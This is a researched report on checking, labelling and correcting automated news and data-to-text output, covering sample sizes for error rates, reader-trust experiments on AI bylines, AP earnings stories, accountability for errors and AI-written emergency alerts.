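If n randomly chosen texts contain no errors, the publisher can be 95 percent confident that the true share of faulty texts is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Thirty clean texts show only that fewer than one in ten is faulty, and 300 show that fewer than one in a hundred is. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand is faulty takes 3,000 clean texts, or about 4,750 texts if one of them contains an error.

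Checking 3,000 stories by Thomson and Reiter's method would cost $90,000 and take 1,500 hours of a researcher's time, at $30 and half an hour per story. An LLM judge could screen them for about $11, leaving people to check only the stories it flags. But if it finds two thirds of the errors, as the best model did on news summaries, the sample has to grow by half, to 4,500 stories, to support the same claim.

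Small samples also give imprecise estimates of ordinary error rates. Finding one faulty story in a sample of 100, which matches AP's estimate for its earnings stories, would be compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to about 5.4 percent. Finding ten in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1.8 percent.

The rule also assumes that the texts are independent of each other, and automated texts often aren't. For example, 3,000 error-free forecasts from a single calm day would mostly repeat the same few phrases and give no evidence of how the program describes a storm. Similarly, 3,000 error-free earnings stories could not have revealed the Netflix error if none of the companies had split its shares. The sample should include different days and seasons, and unusual cases.

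### Weighting errors by harm

A plain count treats all errors alike. In Thomson and Reiter's basketball example, a wrong arena name counts as one error, and so would naming the wrong winner. In an earnings story, giving a company's old headquarters would count the same as reporting a profit as a loss.

Suppose one generator makes ten errors in 1,000 earnings stories, all outdated addresses, and another makes two, both reporting a profit as a loss. The second makes a fifth as many errors. But if the publisher decides that a reversed result does as much harm as 20 wrong addresses, the first generator's errors score 10 for harm and the second's score 40.

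The figure of 20 is a guess, because the harm of an error is hard to quantify. Sorting errors into a few broad classes, each with its own limit, is easier to defend than using a single total. Translation researchers already ask annotators to label errors as major or minor. A publisher might accept one wrong address in a hundred stories but only one reversed result in ten thousand. It should set these limits before it sees the evaluation results.

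The acceptable number of errors also depends on what the report is for. Thomson and Reiter suggest a limit of one error per story, and preferably 0.1, for sports reports, which are mainly entertainment. For medical reports that help doctors make decisions, they suggest fewer than 0.001 errors per report.

Omissions also need their own category. Marking errors in a text can't show what the text leaves out, so Kasner and colleagues advise combining it with other methods. One option is to check the report against a list of expected facts. ESPN's recap of Alex Morgan's last match needed such a check, because it didn't mention that the match was her last.

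Setting limits by harm also changes which texts to check. If gales occur on one day in 50, a random sample of 3,000 marine forecasts contains about 60 for gale days. If none of those 60 has an error, the publisher can conclude from the 3/n rule only that fewer than 5 percent of gale forecasts are wrong. That limit is far too weak for the forecasts that matter most to a crew. The publisher would have to sample gale days separately and, if the program has not yet covered many, run it on stored data from past storms.

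## Labelling, correcting and earning readers' trust

A publisher that has checked a large enough sample of its reports knows roughly how often they are wrong, but readers usually don't. They see the text, and sometimes a line saying that a computer wrote it. Since 2014, researchers have asked readers to rate automated reports. The ratings depend on both the text and the label, and separating the two effects takes some care.

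### The text and the label

In 2014 Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University gave 46 Swedish students of media and communication a recap of an American football game. According to the Tow Center's *For News Consumers*, some read a version written by software and the others read one by a journalist, and nobody knew which they had. *How readers perceive computer-generated news articles* (2014) reports that the students could not tell the two versions apart, and that they found the software's text descriptive and boring but also objective and trustworthy. The differences in the ratings were small, and 46 people are too few to measure them well. Because nobody saw a label, the experiment tested only the text.

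*Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016) describes another early experiment, by van der Kaa and Krahmer, that tested only the effect of the label. All 232 Dutch participants read a computer-written story, but some saw a byline that credited a journalist. The 168 ordinary news readers rated the story about the same either way, while the 64 journalists found it more trustworthy when it was credited to a journalist.

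Graefe and his colleagues then varied both the actual writer and the byline in one experiment. In December 2014, 986 people from a German online panel each rated an article about a second-division soccer match and one about a carmaker's shares. A journalist or a program had written each article, and the byline was sometimes false. The table shows the size of each effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect link. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

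| Rating | Who really wrote the article | Whom the byline named |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.20, in favour of the computer | 0.05, in favour of the journalist |
| Journalistic expertise | 0.10, in favour of the computer | no significant effect |
| Readability | 0.27, in favour of the journalist | 0.11, in favour of the journalist |

The text affected readers' ratings more than the byline did. Correctly labelled computer articles scored 2.2 out of 5 for readability and correctly labelled human ones 2.9, so readers didn't much enjoy either. Readability here measures how entertaining, interesting, vivid and well written readers found an article, not whether they understood it. The experiment used only four articles, so an apparent difference between computer and human writing may come from the particular soccer reports used.

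Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 experiments with 4,473 participants. They had to leave out Clerwall's experiment because it gave no effect sizes. They measured the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. In the table, figures above zero favour human writers.

| Rating | Same text, different label | Different text, no label |
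|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Quality | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Readability | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Graefe and Bohlken draw no conclusions from the last column, because the human articles in these experiments may have been better than the automated ones. The label column avoids this problem because everybody read the same text. People rated the text higher when they believed a person had written it.

The readability figures are too large to believe. An effect of 3.8 would mean that practically every reader of an automated article rated it below the average for the human ones. The experiment with 986 readers is one of the twelve studies, and its effects, converted to the same measure, are only about 0.6 for the text and 0.2 for the label. Graefe and Bohlken collected both standard errors and standard deviations from the studies. Dividing by a standard error instead of a standard deviation would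 produce figures like these, because standard errors are much smaller, but it is unclear whether that happened. The direction of the effect is probably right, because the individual experiments found the same one.

A later review of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, found that naming a machine as the author slightly lowered credibility.

### Labels that mention AI

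Those early experiments mostly used text generated from rules and templates. More recent ones test the label "AI", which readers may now associate with chatbots. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 Americans an AI-generated story about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the investigation of Hunter Biden. Some readers also saw a label disclosing the use of AI. They rated the news organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among readers who saw no label. The two groups rated the article's accuracy and fairness about the same.

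The loss of trust was largest among people who already trusted the news most, and there was none among those who didn't trust it at all. It also largely disappeared when the story ended with a list of its sources. More than 80 percent of the participants nevertheless wanted news organisations to disclose their use of AI, so publishers lose a little trust by doing what readers ask.

Readers found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. This could tempt publishers to choose the mildest label, regardless of how much of the text the software wrote.

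In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues compared articles with no AI label, a one-line label, and a detailed label that described the steps AI had taken, promised that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. They recruited 40 people but excluded six who had overlooked or skipped a label despite instructions to read it. After reading unlabelled articles, half of the remaining 34 said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44 percent after one-line labels and 28 percent after detailed ones. Detailed labels also lowered trust in the lifestyle articles, but not in the political ones. Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed labels.

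The experiment was small, with 16 people in the one-line group and 18 in the other. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so boredom could explain some of the drop in subscriptions. Still, the results suggest that asking readers which label they like is a poor way to predict how they will react to it.

Hiding the use of AI may damage readers' trust more than disclosing it. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) describes an experiment with 997 people in which an AI byline at the top made no significant difference to credibility, but readers who learned only afterwards that AI had been involved rated both the article and its source as less credible. The results are preliminary and conflict with those of Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), whose 207 participants found an AI source less credible on any topic and were less willing to share political news with an AI label.

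Readers may mind automation less in weather, sports and earnings reports than these experiments suggest, because several of the experiments used political news. Toff and Simon cite a 2023 Swiss survey in which only 29 percent of people were willing to read news made entirely by AI, compared with 84 percent for news made without it. Acceptance of AI was highest for routine subjects such as the weather and the stock market.

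### Why trust is a poor guide to accuracy

Readers may trust a report that isn't trustworthy. A well-written but false earnings story can score as well as a true one, because raters don't have the company's accounts in front of them. The marine forecast readers who called SumTime-Mousam's texts more accurate were also giving an opinion. Graefe and Bohlken point out that researchers have generally overlooked whether improving a text's actual quality improves its ratings.

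Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and false texts about science, with and without a label disclosing the use of AI. The label made the correct texts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. A publisher that relied on the label to make readers cautious would have made them worse at telling true from false. These were science texts on social media, and the effect may not carry over to match reports, where readers can often check the score.

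Readers can also call a correct message inaccurate because it came too late. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026) examined posts by people who had received earthquake warnings on their phones. Those whose warning arrived during or after the shaking generally called it inaccurate. The earthquake was real, so a seismologist would count the alert as correct, but it came too late to be useful. The users' definition seems the better one for a warning, but their complaints are not a count of false alarms.

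### Trading on automated earnings stories

Buying a share is a bigger commitment than answering a survey question. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied how investors responded when AP began covering thousands of small companies automatically. Researchers normally can't tell whether people trade because of an article or because of the event it reports. This case made it easier to tell, because AP had started covering the companies when stories became cheap to produce, not because the companies had become more newsworthy. The stories also appeared hours after the press releases and contained only public information.

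Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist* summarises the published study, which covers 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million, from early 2012 to late 2015. AP introduced the automated stories in stages, so the researchers could compare companies that already had them with companies that did not yet. Once AP's software covered a company, trading after its earnings announcements rose by 11 percent on average. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) gives 38 percent, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

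Simmons (2017) adds that investors could buy or sell more shares without moving the price, which makes trading cheaper. The extra trades seem to have come from private investors. Professionals had read the numbers within seconds, and the stories had no effect on how quickly prices reflected the results.

The study shows that people act on automated text even when it contains nothing new, but it measured trading, not errors, so it doesn't show that they were right to do so. Blankespoor told Simmons that the researchers couldn't see who was reading the stories. Some readers may have relied on the figures, while others may only have been reminded of the company.

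If a story wrongly reported that a small company had beaten its forecast, someone who bought shares because of it would pay a price that already reflected the true, disappointing results. They would own a share they didn't want but wouldn't have overpaid much for it. Buyers are less protected when few professionals follow the company, because a handful of misled buyers might then move the price. AP generally published stories about such companies without anyone reading them first. DeHaan offered the reassurance that the data came from "a reliable, human-vetted source", but the Netflix story shows that this is not always enough.

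### What to tell readers

Publishers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. They have roughly five choices, and can combine them.

| What the reader gets | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beatline's podcasts | Readers may find out later and feel deceived |
| A byline | *Forbes*: "by Narrative Science" | Few readers know what Narrative Science is |
| A source line | AP names the software company and the data supplier | It leaves out whether an editor read the story |
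| A method note | The detailed label that Prajod and colleagues tested | It is long, and many people skip it |
| A link to the data | AP's link to a Zacks report on the company's shares | Few readers are likely to follow it |

AP ended its Apple story with the line "This story was generated by Automated Insights using data from Zacks Investment Research," which Columbia Journalism Review reprinted. The line linked to a page about the software and to Zacks's report on Apple.

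The data link in an automated story should lead to the original record, because a data supplier's page may repeat the supplier's mistake. For an earnings story, the original record is the company's press release, and for a match report, it is the official statistics. When a false report of an earthquake in Santa Barbara appeared in 2017, a link to the USGS page would have shown readers at once that the earthquake dated from 1925.

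The line should also tell readers whether a person has checked the story. Participants in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues wanted this information, but the one-line labels left it out. AP's unedited earnings stories would have needed something like "A program wrote this story from Zacks data, and no editor read it before publication." This would probably lower trust, but it would give readers a sound reason to check a figure before acting on it.

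The line should also specify the kind of software used. "AI" can mean a template that inserts Zacks's numbers into a journalist's sentences or a language model that may invent a winning streak, and these produce different kinds of errors. A vague description is little better. One label in the experiment described an AI tool as having added "an extra layer to the editing process", and a participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant.

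Fifteen participants suggested a short label with more detail behind a link or an icon. This looks like the best compromise, because the label can stay within a sentence or two while sceptical readers can click through to details such as the latest measured error rate, how many stories the publisher checked to get it, and a list of past corrections. None of these experiments tested whether publishing an error rate raises or lowers trust, but it would give readers a better basis for judging a story's accuracy than its prose.

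### Correcting one fault in thousands of stories

A faulty rule affects every story whose data trigger it, whereas a reporter's mistake usually affects only one article. For example, a percentage formula can report a return to profit as a fall. If 4 percent of companies return to profit each quarter, the formula causes errors in 120 of every 3,000 quarterly stories, or 960 stories if nobody notices for two years.

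When a template produces faulty stories, the publisher should first stop using it, since it may still be producing more. The next step is to find the affected stories. This is easy when the fault is in a rule, if the publisher has kept the input data, the version of the rules and the published text of every story. For example, if the rule mishandles companies that moved from loss to profit, a search for those companies returns the exact list.

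If a language model mixes up two players in one report, the publisher has no faulty rule to trace the error to. It can only check everything the model has written for that kind of error, and the check will miss some. Running the model again can't replace a saved copy of the report, because the new text may differ from what readers saw.

Software can write the 960 corrections, but someone should read a sample, since the corrected rule could contain a new mistake. Stories that reversed good and bad news should be corrected first, while an old address in the company description can wait. A weather publisher needs to replace forecasts that are still in force and alert anyone who has already received them. Correcting an expired forecast helps only people who want to study the errors.

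Corrections also have to reach the copies on other sites, and AP's correction of the Netflix story did not reach all of them. A news agency can give each story a permanent number and send the correction under the same number, so that its customers' software replaces the old text. It should then check a few customers' sites to see whether the text has changed.

Each corrected story needs a note that explains what was wrong. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, collects cases of faulty or undisclosed AI text in the press, though most involve chatbots and invented authors rather than stories generated from data. *The Guardian* replaced one article with a notice that it had taken the piece down "for editorial reasons", which did not tell readers what they had been reading. The Australian site Crikey published an article explaining why it had retracted a piece written with AI's help. If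 a fault has affected hundreds of stories, a public page listing them all would also show the scale of the problem, which readers cannot see from a note on a single story.

### Who answers for an error

Zacks, Automated Insights and AP all had a part in the false Netflix story, and each could blame another. *Incident 566* in the AI Incident Database covers the school sports recaps that Gannett suspended. It lists Lede AI as the developer and Gannett as the company that used the software, and also counts Gannett among those harmed.

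That may fairly describe Gannett's relationship with its supplier, but it would be a poor answer to a player's parents, who have no contract with Lede AI and may never have heard of it. They read the local paper, and only the paper could have held the story back. The publisher should answer to readers for every error, including errors in data it bought. Blankespoor told Simmons that an algorithm contains human decisions about which information to use and how to word it. A publisher that doesn't make those decisions itself accepts them by publishing the stories.

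The data supplier and the software company should answer to the publisher, on terms set in their contracts. A publisher could require the supplier to report stock splits before they take effect and to send corrections within an hour, and require the software company to test every new rule on stored data. It needs to know which of them caused an error to prevent the next one. Naming both in the source line helps readers judge the story, but the publisher remains responsible for it.

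The same division works for small publishers. Two participants in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues cared less about the content of the label than about who made the disclosure, and trusted certain outlets to use AI responsibly. A site that blames its software after every mistake would soon lose that trust.

### AI and emergency messages

People may have to act on an emergency message before they can check it. Bittle (2026) gives an example in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026 as a Category 3 storm, a local emergency manager in Alabama used an AI chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet", a band of very strong winds, might threaten the coast. He published the graphic, but it was wrong. A meteorologist reported it to Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety.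 Myers said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

Most emergency agencies don't allow their staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe it is already widely used in state and local offices. There is a reasonable case for using it, because emergency managers are often bad at writing alerts quickly. They use jargon that the public may not understand, and they leave out information. A language model can turn a technical warning into plain sentences in seconds, which would be valuable during a hurricane.

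How often a language model gives false reassurance about severe weather depends heavily on the data it is given. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested answers about places where the US National Weather Service had issued real alerts. Without the alerts in its input, the model gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases, or 38 percent, by describing calm conditions or telling people that there was no immediate threat. With the alerts, it did so in none of the same cases. By the usual calculation, the true rate with alerts could still be as high as 5 percent, and the study's author judged all the answers alone, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

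An agency that wants help with writing should therefore give a language model the official warning and ask only for a rewording. Software can then compare every place, time and wind speed in the draft with the warning. A template would be safer still, because it can't leave out the instruction to move inland if that is part of the fixed text, and the agency can test the wording on residents before the hurricane season. A language model is more useful for questions that no template covers, such as how to move a relative who uses a wheelchair.

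Requiring a person to approve each message is sensible, but it would not have stopped the Alabama graphic, because the emergency manager published it himself. He needed someone who knew enough about wind to see that it was wrong, and the meteorologist saw the graphic only after it was public.
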